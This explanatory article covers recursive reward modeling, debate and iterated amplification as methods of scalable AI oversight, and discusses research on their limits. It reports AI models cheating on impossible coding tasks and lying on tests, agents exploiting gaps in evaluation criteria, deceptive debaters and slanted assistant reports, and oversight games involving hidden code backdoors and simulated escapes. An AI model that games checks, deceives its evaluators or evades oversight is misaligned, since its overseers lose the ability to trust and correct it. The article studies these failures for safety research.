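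In their view, deciding whether an advanced AI system is safe involves many such tasks. Researchers can't put the system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to study something else, such as its answers in honesty tests or the behavior of a weaker model, and judge how much this reveals about the advanced system.

They also have to combine many results. Suppose that ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and that each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and it has a one in ten chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect connections like this to be common and hard to spot in automated research, because copies of the same model may produce all the papers.

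Training on human approval makes the problem worse because it removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, but physicists abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. But a company relying on a mistaken safety assessment might deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

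Bowkis and colleagues list recursive reward modeling among the methods that may not be good enough. If people divide an evaluation into smaller parts, some parts will still need difficult judgment, and somebody has to combine the connected results correctly. They grant that dividing the work helps when each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how far this holds for alignment research. They also cite errors by existing models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. This is weaker support for their argument because the evaluators caught the cheating.

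Leike had replied to the general worry in 2022. He argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, purely human research would be in trouble too. A person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else that the solution worked, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. This is a good reason to hope that the assumption is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

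The comparison with human research is also imperfect. Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work. They may lack this evidence about an AI system and would then have to inspect its research more carefully.

In an online exchange, Leike also responded to the point about correlated errors. He agreed that it was a concern but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could adjust their instructions to avoid such errors. That would work only for errors that people can recognize. He remained optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), although he noted that several models trained with heavy reinforcement learning had lied or cheated on tests.

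Carlsmith argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging because they can rely on experiments and mathematics. Their record is worse for conceptual work, such as philosophy, which they can assess only by thinking about it. He also doubts that assistance can always make up for missing expertise. A huge team of average crowd workers would probably fail to evaluate new research in string theory, even with the task split up and AI systems debating the issues for them.

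This seems more plausible than a single answer for the whole field. It would make the second assumption fairly safe for experimental alignment research but much less safe for conceptual research.

### What the proposal leaves out

Leike and colleagues consider only one agent and one user. They set aside whose preferences an agent should follow, how to trade off the preferences of different people, and when an agent should disobey. They call these questions the preference payload and acknowledge their "obvious importance". They think reward modeling is compatible with any ethical or legal framework, as long as people can supply enough feedback.

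Leike and his colleagues offer the proposal as a set of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling can scale. They warn that success is not guaranteed and that the proposal is not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

Even a single user's judgment may be unreliable. In an online discussion of the proposal, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argued that human judgment is known to be safe only in a narrow range of situations. A very intelligent agent might transform the user's surroundings in pursuit of its reward, and the user's judgment might fail in these unfamiliar conditions. Dai thought this could count as reward hacking and asked why the proposal did not discuss it.

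Leike agreed that the problem was important. Anyone who relies on human feedback has to be confident in the person giving it, or at least that this person will notice when their judgment is unreliable and ask for help or defer to another process. He said DeepMind was thinking about this, but that the proposal focused on aligning one agent with one user because he and his colleagues considered that the hardest technical part.

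Dai did not think the problem could be divided this way. Dai argued that it is hard even to define what aligning an agent with a user means without understanding how that user's judgment can fail. Dai asked readers to imagine that the user is an AI system with only partly learned values. Its judgments are reasonable in familiar situations, but elsewhere they are a mixture of "I don't know" and random guesses. If an agent optimized for those judgments and ended up far outside the familiar range, then under a simple definition, the agent would still be aligned with its user. Dai expected many people to find this unacceptable.

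Dai's imaginary user has the same weakness as the frozen reward models in the Atari experiments. Online feedback can correct a reward model, but the proposal has no comparable way to correct the user. Evaluation assistants might warn the user about unfamiliar situations, but they would have learned what to warn about from the same user's feedback. Dai accepted that aligning an agent with a user assumed to be safe could be good practice for the full problem, as long as researchers were clear about what would remain unsolved.

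## How the recursion is meant to work

Even a user with sound judgment cannot evaluate every kind of work alone, so Leike and colleagues propose also using reward modeling to train assistants that help the user evaluate it.

### The procedure

The user starts by training an agent, A₁, on a task simple enough to judge unaided. A₁ then helps the user evaluate the work of a second agent, A₂, and A₂'s reward model learns from the user's better-informed feedback. A₂ can help evaluate A₃, and so on.

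The assistant helps the user evaluate the main agent's work rather than doing part of the task. If A₂ writes software, for example, A₁ might look for bugs in it. In the discussion below Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a forum post announcing the proposal, one reader asked how the method would deal with a question like "what is 1+2+3+4?", mistakenly assuming that an agent would split the sum into 1+2 and 3+4. Jan Leike replied that in recursive reward modeling "decomposition only happens on the evaluation". The main agent would answer the whole question, and any assistants would help the user check the answer.

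An assistant could look up background information, summarize large amounts of data or solve small problems for the user. It could also examine the inner workings of the main agent's neural network. Its task has to be simpler and narrower than the main agent's, or the user would gain nothing by training it first. The proposal relies here on evaluation being easier than producing the work. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the same reasoning applies at every level. An assistant that only evaluates has an easier job than the agent that does the work, so the assistant is itself easier to evaluate.

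Training the agents one after another is simplest to understand, but Leike and colleagues think it may make more sense to train them together. An assistant that finished training early would have practiced on the work of weak agents, and might misjudge the better or stranger work of a strong one. Frozen reward models had a similar problem in the Atari experiments. With joint training, the assistant keeps practicing on the kind of work it has to evaluate. The agents could also share parts of their networks, or even be copies of one agent playing opposing roles.

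As the number of levels grows, the user leaves more of the details of evaluation to the assistants. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager evaluates a few people, with help from other teams, and adjusts their pay. The managers' own bosses judge them by how well their teams do. The user would be involved at every level, teaching the workers their jobs, teaching the managers how to evaluate, and instructing the chief executive. The whole company could do work that no single person could do or even evaluate quickly. The comparison assumes that every employee is very competent, which is rarely true of real companies.

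### Designing a computer chip

In the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, Leike explained the method with the example of an agent that designs computer chips. The agent produces an enormous plan that no person could fully understand, but the user still knows what a good chip should do, such as perform many calculations per second and not overheat.

Each of these criteria becomes a subtask with its own evaluation assistant. One assistant might estimate how the finished chip would score on a speed test, and another might write a report on how the chip handles heat. The user reads these results and combines them into a judgment of the design.

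A report on heat may itself be too technical for the user to evaluate. Leike would then ask again what makes such a report good. The user might want to know whether it covers every part of the chip that gets hot and whether its calculations are right. Each question becomes a smaller subtask for another assistant. The user continues in this way until a person can judge every remaining subtask directly.

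The user therefore plans from the chip designer down to the simplest subtasks, then trains the agents in the reverse order. The user first trains the assistants on the simplest subtasks by giving them feedback directly. Once these assistants work well enough, they help the user train the ones a level higher. The user trains the chip designer last, because evaluating its work requires all the other agents.

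The full tree of assistants is far too slow to evaluate everything the chip designer tries during training. If each evaluation had three criteria and there were three levels of assistants, the tree would contain 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 assistants, with people judging or combining results at many points. Leike's solution is to train one more model, the chip designer's reward model, to predict the full tree's evaluation. The tree then evaluates only some of the designs, and the reward model predicts its evaluation of the rest.

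The chip designer could therefore exploit two kinds of mistakes. The tree may approve a bad design, or the reward model may wrongly predict that the tree would approve it. Online feedback can correct the reward model's mistakes, as it did in Atari, but here each correction requires a full evaluation by the tree instead of a few seconds of a contractor's time.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike added two safeguards. He wanted to select work for full evaluation at random from everything the system does, so that the reward model would not have to make predictions about unfamiliar kinds of work. He also wanted people to be able to check any verdict by judging each assistant's work separately and then moving up the tree. Evaluation would continue after training, so that a highly capable system always had some chance of being evaluated.

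The tree also needs a bottom level where a person can tell good work from bad. Leike doubted that such a level exists for every subject, and gave moral philosophy as an example. A user could judge whether a book on ethics was new, interesting and intuitively plausible. But real progress in ethics might require changing the user's values, and Leike did not know how anyone would evaluate whether the change was in the right direction.

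### Choosing the criteria

In their main example, Leike and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Its evaluation assistants summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess how well the prose flows. Most educated people could do these jobs even if they could not write a good novel, and each job involves writing much less text.

But the list of criteria has to be complete. The agent is trained to do well on the listed criteria, and if the list leaves something out, the agent "might optimize it in an arbitrary (i.e. undesirable) direction". The list above omits originality, for example, so an agent could do well by copying the plot of a famous novel, which is easier than inventing a good one. The user might never find out, even if every assistant did its job perfectly.

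The user also has to combine the results into a single judgment. In the slides for a talk, *Scalable agent alignment*, Leike (2019) gave the example of evaluating a research paper. Four assistants check whether the paper is well written, whether it is novel, and whether its experiments and its proofs are correct. Three of them answer yes, one question doesn't apply, and the paper gets a thumbs-up. This case is easy because the assistants all agree. If the paper were novel but one of its experiments had a minor error, the user would have to decide how much the error matters, which none of the four assistants has learned to do.

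Somebody has to draw up the criteria. In the 2018 proposal, one agent could suggest a list and another could point out what is missing. The researchers could also test a list by seeing how the work turns out in the real world. In the 2019 interview, Leike expected a human expert to write the criteria for the foreseeable future. He thought this would be enough for many tasks, with trees perhaps three or five levels deep. Beyond that, in what Leike called "very, very far future stuff", people might not know how to divide up the evaluation, so an agent would have to learn to do it and people would judge its suggestions.

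It is reasonable to have an expert set the criteria for evaluating a chip, because engineers already have long lists of things that can go wrong with one. For a new kind of task, people may discover a missing criterion only after an agent has exploited its absence. A second agent that looks for missing criteria would help, but training it depends on people recognizing good suggestions.

### The analogy with complexity theory

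Leike and colleagues also make a more theoretical argument for the recursion, comparing it to problems in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. The comparison first appeared in work on debate, a related method.

Suppose that the user either accepts or rejects each piece of work. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent looks for some behavior x that the user will accept. Write φ(x) for the statement that the user accepts x. The agent then has to show that

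$$\exists x.\ \varphi(x)$$

which means "there is an x such that the user accepts x". One level of assistance turns this into

$$\exists x\ \forall y.\ \varphi(x, y)$$

or "there is an x such that, for all y, the user accepts x after seeing y". The symbols ∃ and ∀ are called quantifiers.

Leike explained the "for all" in his reply to the confused reader. The main agent proposes a plan, x, and the assistant names the largest weakness it can find, y. The user decides whether y is a real weakness and how serious it is, then accepts or rejects the plan. The main agent wins if the user accepts, and the assistant wins otherwise. To be sure of winning, the main agent needs a plan that the user would accept whatever objection the assistant raised.

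Suppose a user must choose between two plans for moving a hospital to a new building. One is cheap but closes the emergency room for a day, which its text mentions only in passing. The other costs more and keeps the emergency room open. A hurried user might accept the cheap plan. An assistant that wins by finding serious weaknesses would point out the closure, so the main agent would do better to propose the other plan. The assistant only has to find one objection that makes the user reject the plan, if there is one, rather than list every possible objection.

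Each further level of assistants adds another quantifier, alternating between "there is" and "for all". Leike and colleagues note that mathematicians can write basically every formal statement they care about with finitely many of these alternations. For example, "there are infinitely many primes" means that for every number n there is a prime p larger than n. Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that recursive reward modeling could cover a very wide range of tasks. This is only suggestive, because the comparison with complexity theory limits how large x and y can be, while n can be any size.

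The analogy is also meant to support the assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same.

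Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up only 44,850 pairs of people. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300, and there are far too many to try. If P and NP were equal, there would be a fast method for this and for thousands of similar problems.

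Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP differ. Aaronson (2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*) describes this as a central algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question, which remains open. But even a proof that P and NP differ would show only that some problems in NP have no fast general solution, not that designing chips or doing alignment research is harder than evaluating the result.

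Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments, commented in the same discussion that the analogy is loose. If the reward function can be anything, finding the action with the highest reward is among the hardest problems in NP. If the reward function could call a perfect solver for NP problems, finding the best action would be harder still, and each extra level of assistance would correspond to a harder class of problems. But training doesn't produce perfect solvers, so in Christiano's words, "you aren't really getting the optimal *a* [action] at each step".

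In the hospital example, the formula requires that the plan have no serious weakness, but in practice the user learns only that the assistant did not find one. This difference is largest when flaws are hard to find, as with a hidden backdoor in code, which is also when the user most needs help.

The analogy also fits some assistants better than others. An assistant that looks for weaknesses has a natural opponent in the main agent, but the assistant that writes a report on a chip's heat only supplies one piece of information, so its task has no obvious "for all". Leike also pointed out that real judgments need not be a simple yes or no.

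### Whether errors accumulate

No agent in the tree will be perfect, and Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger ones in the next. They hope training can be made self-correcting, for example by using several assistants for the same job or by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests that if reward modeling produces aligned agents and errors stay within some limit, one could argue by induction that the whole hierarchy is aligned. A proof by induction establishes that something is true of every natural number by showing that it is true of the number one, and that if it is true of any number, it is also true of the next. Here the argument would start with A₁, which the user can evaluate directly. The next step would be to show that if Aₖ₋₁ is aligned, then training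 with its help makes Aₖ aligned.

In a mathematical proof by induction, the thousandth step is as certain as the first. In recursive reward modeling, however, an agent that is only roughly aligned might help train one that is slightly less aligned, and after enough steps the difference could be large. The argument for the recursion therefore depends on a limit to how much these errors accumulate, which nobody has established.

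Small error rates can compound across levels. Suppose each of five levels gives the right verdict 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and any wrong verdict spoils the result. The chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. For a 99% chance of the right result, each level would have to be right 99.8% of the time.

Suppose that each level uses three assistants and takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, all three are right 85.7% of the time, and exactly two are right 13.5% of the time. The majority is therefore right 99.3% of the time, and the chance that all five levels are right rises to 96%.

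The gain depends on the assistants making different mistakes. The table shows what happens when each assistant is still right 95% of the time but the three share some or all of their errors.

| Checks at each level | One level is right | All five levels are right |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant | 95% | 77% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 99.3% | 96% |
| Majority of three, half of each one's errors shared by all | 97.3% | 87% |
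| Majority of three, all errors shared | 95% | 77% |

The assistants seem likely to share errors because the same user trains them all. Using copies of one agent would reduce the training needed, but it would make a majority vote less useful.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because one wrong verdict does not usually ruin a reward model trained on thousands of verdicts. In most of the Atari games, for example, occasional random mistakes did little harm. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the heat assistant always overlooks the same kind of fault, more feedback doesn't help, and the chip designer may learn to produce designs with that fault.

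In 2019 Leike said that his team had not yet done much work on how errors accumulate. He thought researchers could study part of the question without building a tree of agents, by testing how well an agent learns when its training signal is slightly wrong. The more basic question was whether reward modeling works well with a single level, because the tree cannot work if it doesn't.

### When an assistant corrects the judge

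*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a later experiment with one level of assistance that gives some idea of when help reduces errors. A strong language model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with a setup without a critic, using five pairs of models.

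The critic helped in three of the five pairs, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that equally weights recognizing correct and incorrect answers. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. This is useful for training because an agent rewarded for wrong answers learns to give more of them. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

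In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the work much less often when a critic was present, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence instead of a claim to verify. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks the critic's claims, though they caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

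This suggests that adding a level to a tree of assistants is not automatically an improvement. If the user trusts an assistant's report without checking it, any mistake in it passes up to the next level. The judges in this experiment were language models, so people might behave differently, but they too may stop checking work once an expert has given an opinion.

### Estimates for several levels of oversight

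In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how well oversight would work over several levels. In their model, a trusted AI system oversees a somewhat stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger system becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. They call this nested scalable oversight and intend it to describe methods including recursive reward modeling.

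One analysis treats each step as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

More steps make each opponent easier to beat, because it is only slightly stronger than its overseer, but they also create more chances to fail. The formula for a simple case shows how these effects compete. Let D be the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, n the number of steps, and a the overseer's advantage in the game against an equally able opponent. If general ability improves both roles equally, point for point, the chance of success is

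$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D/n - a)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

When D = 400 and the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58%, and four steps 52%. If the game favors neither side, one step succeeds only 9% of the time and two steps 6%. Dividing the problem into smaller steps therefore helps only when overseeing is easier than escaping oversight for systems of equal ability. The proposal makes a similar assumption about evaluation, but here the opponent is actively trying to deceive.

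To compare overseers and opponents in practice, Engels and colleagues had language models of different strengths play four games against each other. They used the results to estimate the chance of success with the best number of steps when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
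| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

The much higher result for debate is not directly comparable to the others, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. For all four games, the estimates generally fall as the final system gets stronger.

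The games also differed in how much general ability helped each side. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Overseers caught these working backdoors about as often as they caught a weak model's.

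These percentages are rough. Engels and colleagues ran only single steps and calculated the rest by assuming that the steps are independent. That assumption fails badly if an overseer that lets one deceptive system through then relies on it to oversee the next. The general ratings of the models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, spanned only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extrapolate beyond the data. The researchers also told the models to be deceptive, and models that learn deception in training may behave differently.

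The model also leaves out the human user and the narrow evaluation tasks that recursive reward modeling depends on. Each overseer in the model must deal with all of a stronger system's behavior, whereas an evaluation assistant looks at only one aspect of it. These two features could make recursive reward modeling safer than the estimates suggest, provided that the criteria are complete and the user combines the results well.

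## How it relates to amplification and debate

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed debate (in May) and iterated amplification (in October), two other ways to supervise work that people cannot judge alone. Leike and his colleagues compared recursive reward modeling with both. In all three, trained models help a person supervise, but in different ways.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. The method alternates between two steps. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to the current model and combining its answers. This is slow, but the person and the model together can answer questions that the model can't answer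 alone. In the distillation step, the model learns to give the combined answer directly. The improved model then helps the person answer harder questions, and the two steps repeat.

Hubinger (2020), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a compact notation for this in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Amp(M) stands for a person answering questions with access to a model M. In the simplest version, imitative amplification, each model learns to imitate a person who had help from the previous one:

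$$M_{k+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_k)$$

AlphaGo Zero learned in a way similar to iterated amplification. A slow search found better moves than the network's first guess, and the network then learned to guess those moves. But AlphaGo Zero could use the rules of Go to determine who had won, whereas iterated amplification has no external reward function. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested iterated amplification on algorithmic problems and found that it could learn complex behavior efficiently.

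### Debate

In debate, two models take turns making short statements about a question, up to a fixed limit. A person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the scheme in *AI safety via debate*, where they train a single model to play both sides.

"AI safety via debate" also introduced the comparison with complexity theory that Leike and his colleagues later borrowed. A person who judges answers directly can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same person could handle PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding which player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Nobody can check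 every possible game, but the judge could learn the answer by watching two perfect players play one game.

In the experiment in "AI safety via debate", the judge was a program that recognized handwritten digits from a few pixels, and two debaters competed to convince it. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The judge saw the same number of pixels with and without debate, so the improvement must have come from which pixels it saw.

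### One research plan under three schemes

Suppose a hospital wants a plan for testing a new sleeping pill. Choosing at random who gets the pill would be better than giving it to patients who ask for it and comparing their sleep with everyone else's. The patients who ask probably slept worse to begin with, which would make the comparison misleading.

Under imitative amplification, a person writes the plan with the model's help. They might ask the model how many patients the trial needs, how to choose who gets the pill and how to measure sleep. They combine the answers into a plan, and the model learns to write the same plan without the intermediate questions. If the person never asks how to choose the patients, the model may learn to make the same mistake.

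Under recursive reward modeling, the agent writes the whole plan. One assistant checks whether the two groups of patients are comparable, and another checks whether there are enough patients. The user reads both reports and judges the plan, and the reward model learns to predict that judgment.

In debate, one model defends the plan and the other attacks it. The attacker would point out that people who ask for sleeping pills tend to sleep badly, and the defender would have to answer. The judge picks a winner, and both models train on the result.

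| Scheme | What the person does | What the scheme divides up | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Asks the model questions and combines its answers | The task | The person's finished answer, as an example to imitate |
| Recursive reward modeling | Judges the finished work with help from assistants | The evaluation | Predictions of the person's judgment |
| Debate | Picks the more truthful and useful debater | Nothing in advance, since the debaters choose what to argue about | Winning or losing |

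Recursive reward modeling resembles debate when an assistant's job is to find the largest weakness in a plan. Leike acknowledged the similarity in the comments on Vika's forum post, but said that in recursive reward modeling the human is more closely involved and the assistant's help does not have to be text.

### Judging outcomes or imitating experts

Leike and colleagues considered training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning one step at a time, which is closer to imitative amplification. Their example is estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year and how long shops and households store them. If six million people each eat half a pineapple a year, and each pineapple spends a week in storage, the answer is 6,000,000 × 0.5 ÷ 52, or about 58,000.

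A model that had learned to reason like this could answer the smaller questions the same way. Developers could then run many copies of it, train another model to predict the final answer without the steps, or find and remove inconsistencies in the expert's reasoning. If the expert's reasoning serves the user's intentions, one could hope the faster version does too.

Leike and his colleagues concede that imitating expert reasoning aims for better interpretability and more trust than recursive reward modeling does. They preferred to judge outcomes because imitation might not be economically competitive. Whether it is depends on how good the expert's reasoning is and on whether the task is easier to judge than to do.

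They also doubted imitation more generally, because some of the most important thinking barely shows in what an expert does. A researcher might solve a problem by noticing that it resembles one in another field, and a model would have trouble learning this from the researcher's actions alone. Still, they thought agents trained by imitation could be useful as research assistants for other alignment work.

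An agent trained on outcomes can reach a good plan by any reasoning that works, including reasoning no expert would have thought of. The user may give feedback on that reasoning but doesn't have to, and Leike and his colleagues admit that giving such feedback could be difficult if the agent's network is hard to interpret. In the sleeping pill example, the user might get a better plan but have less idea why the agent chose it.

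### The dispute over novelty

Vika's post called the proposal a "new" research agenda. Wei Dai asked whether it was a subset of Christiano's agenda, and linked to an earlier post in which Christiano had proposed applying reward modeling recursively. Christiano had described such a scheme in March 2017. In that scheme, a person who could consult the current agent thousands of times would provide the judgments used to learn a reward, the next agent would train on that reward, and the process would repeat.

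Apart from his concern about credit, Dai was glad that more people would work on Christiano's agenda but disappointed that DeepMind probably wouldn't offer an approach with an independent chance of success. Two research programs based on the same idea may fail for the same reason.

Leike replied that he was "not entirely sure" how recursive reward modeling and amplification were related. While developing recursive reward modeling, he and his colleagues had thought of amplification as the imitation of expert reasoning, and so as something quite different. He had since come to see amplification as a very broad framework that included debate and even AlphaGo, and said it wasn't obvious to him what would not count as an example.

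Christiano confirmed that the amplification framework was very general. It covers any procedure that makes an agent more capable, combined with any procedure that trains an efficient agent from the result, and it doesn't require a human. He thought recursive reward modeling fit the framework, though he understood that the DeepMind researchers had arrived at it mostly independently. He disagreed that debate fit, because it does not obviously have this structure. But he and Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate proposal, believed that debate and amplification would probably either both work or both fail.

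Christiano added that he had introduced the concept mainly as a tool for analysis, not to claim the area as his own, and that he hoped he hadn't made it harder for others to get credit for ideas that happened to fit it.

Dai seems to have been right about the central idea, since Leike and his colleagues themselves call recursive reward modeling an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modeling in place of imitation or supervised learning. They claim a more modest contribution than the word "new" suggests, saying that they combined existing work into one account and added much more detail about the challenges and how researchers might address them. Dai's worry about shared failures remains, and it would also apply to debate if Christiano is right that amplification and debate would succeed or fail together.

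### What unlimited training would produce

Hubinger compared the schemes partly by asking what each would produce if training were perfect and unlimited. He chose one version of each and warned that its inventors might describe it differently.

Imitative amplification would produce a model that behaves like an enormous tree of people. The person at the top answers a question by passing smaller questions to other people, who can do the same. Christiano calls this tree HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Because the tree contains only people, its safety depends on who they are and what they do. Its abilities depend on whether people can always break a hard problem into easier ones. If some problems require a flash of insight that no group of people could reproduce by breaking the problem down, the model won't solve them.

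Recursive reward modeling would also produce a tree, but one that contains models as well as people. Each model maximizes a reward learned from a person who consults another model. Hubinger considers it a very open question whether this tree would be safe. Nobody knows exactly what a single round of reward modeling would produce in the limit, and the tree contains many such rounds. Some of its models could be deceptive.

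The scheme's main advantage over HCH is that these models can come up with ideas no person would have. They also learn from delayed rewards, so they can carry out long-term strategies that would not win immediate approval. Hubinger sees danger in both abilities. If the models have different goals for the final result, they might compete for control of the tree, making it less useful and less safe. For example, an assistant that checks the sleeping pill trial might slant its report to favor the outcome it prefers.

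Hubinger discusses checking that a model is myopic as a safeguard for amplification. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what HCH would output, and not by the output's consequences. If an agent learns from rewards over many steps, developers may not be able to apply this check to each step. They could try to verify that the agent's goals don't extend beyond the current episode, but Hubinger expects that to be harder.

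With unlimited training, debate would produce a model that takes whatever position is most likely to win. This is what people want if honest and helpful advice wins most often. But if arguments with many parts are harder to defend, whether or not they are true, the true position will sometimes lose.

Hubinger also asked whether developers would use these schemes, and divided the question into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A scheme is training competitive if a developer with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it to train a system without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do what people want from advanced AI.

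Recursive reward modeling has the advantage of needing only feedback for training, but it has to train one general model on many poorly defined tasks. Debate relies on self-play, which worked very well for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, but those games did not need a person to decide who had won. Hubinger suggests training another model to predict the judge's decisions, which could create safety problems of its own. Such a model would be much like a reward model, and debaters might learn to exploit its mistakes.

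Hubinger argues that debate could in theory perform better than recursive reward modeling. If debaters can question earlier copies of each other, debate can in principle solve problems in NEXP, a class far larger than NP. He says recursive reward modeling can solve only problems in NP. The 2018 proposal suggests a higher limit, since in its analogy each added level of assistants makes harder problems solvable. Hubinger adds that the difference might hardly matter in practice, because no real model is arbitrarily strong.

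### Can people judge a debate?

Debate assumes that telling the truth is easier than lying. Leike and colleagues wanted evidence on whether this assumption still holds when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge a debate accurately if the debaters are better than the judges at persuasion and deception.

The first question soon ran into the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a debater with the wrong answer can make an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater has no short reply. A debater might defend the flawed trial with a hundred steps of statistics, and its opponent may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. An evaluation assistant could likewise fail to find the flaw when the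 user asks for the plan's largest weakness.

Experiments on the second question gave mixed results. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a story. A year later Michael and colleagues found that debate did help, on questions from the same collection. They attributed the difference to longer debates, judges who couldn't read the story at all, and letting those judges ask questions. Part of the benefit may therefore come from debaters quoting passages that the judge can't otherwise see, which wouldn't help someone who already has the whole research plan.

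Debate also needs at least one of the two models to argue for the right answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a single untrusted model. Developers can save a model's state and restore it later, so the checker can ask a question, rewind the model and ask another. Because the model doesn't remember the first question, it can't adjust its second answer to fit its first.

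The method works for computations that combine many small judgments and would give the same result even if a small share of them were wrong. The model can then reach a false result only by getting many judgments wrong, so random checks are likely to find an error. If more than 5% must be wrong, 60 random checks will find an error at least 95% of the time. In one test, a checker typically needed about 76 judgments, even for a computation that used 67 million.

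It is less clear that this would help with a research plan, where one bad decision about who gets the drug can ruin a clinical trial. The guarantee also fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the checker does not rewind.

### A critic as a source of rewards

The 2026 experiment by Elasky and colleagues is as relevant to recursive reward modeling as it is to debate. It tested whether a critic could help a weak judge give more accurate rewards to a stronger model. The critic was free to agree with the answer, so it acted much like an evaluation assistant. It helped the judge in three of five pairs of models.

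The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with known solutions. The judge always saw the problem and the proposed answer, so the critic could not help just by revealing hidden information. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how much the critic changed the judge's score compared with when the judge heard only a defense of the answer.

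| Task | Stronger model (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

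The small changes for gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-35B are not statistically significant. In the other three pairs, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers when there was a critic, and rejected about as many correct answers as before. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also tried adding a second defender instead of a critic, which used a similar amount of computing but did not produce the same benefit.

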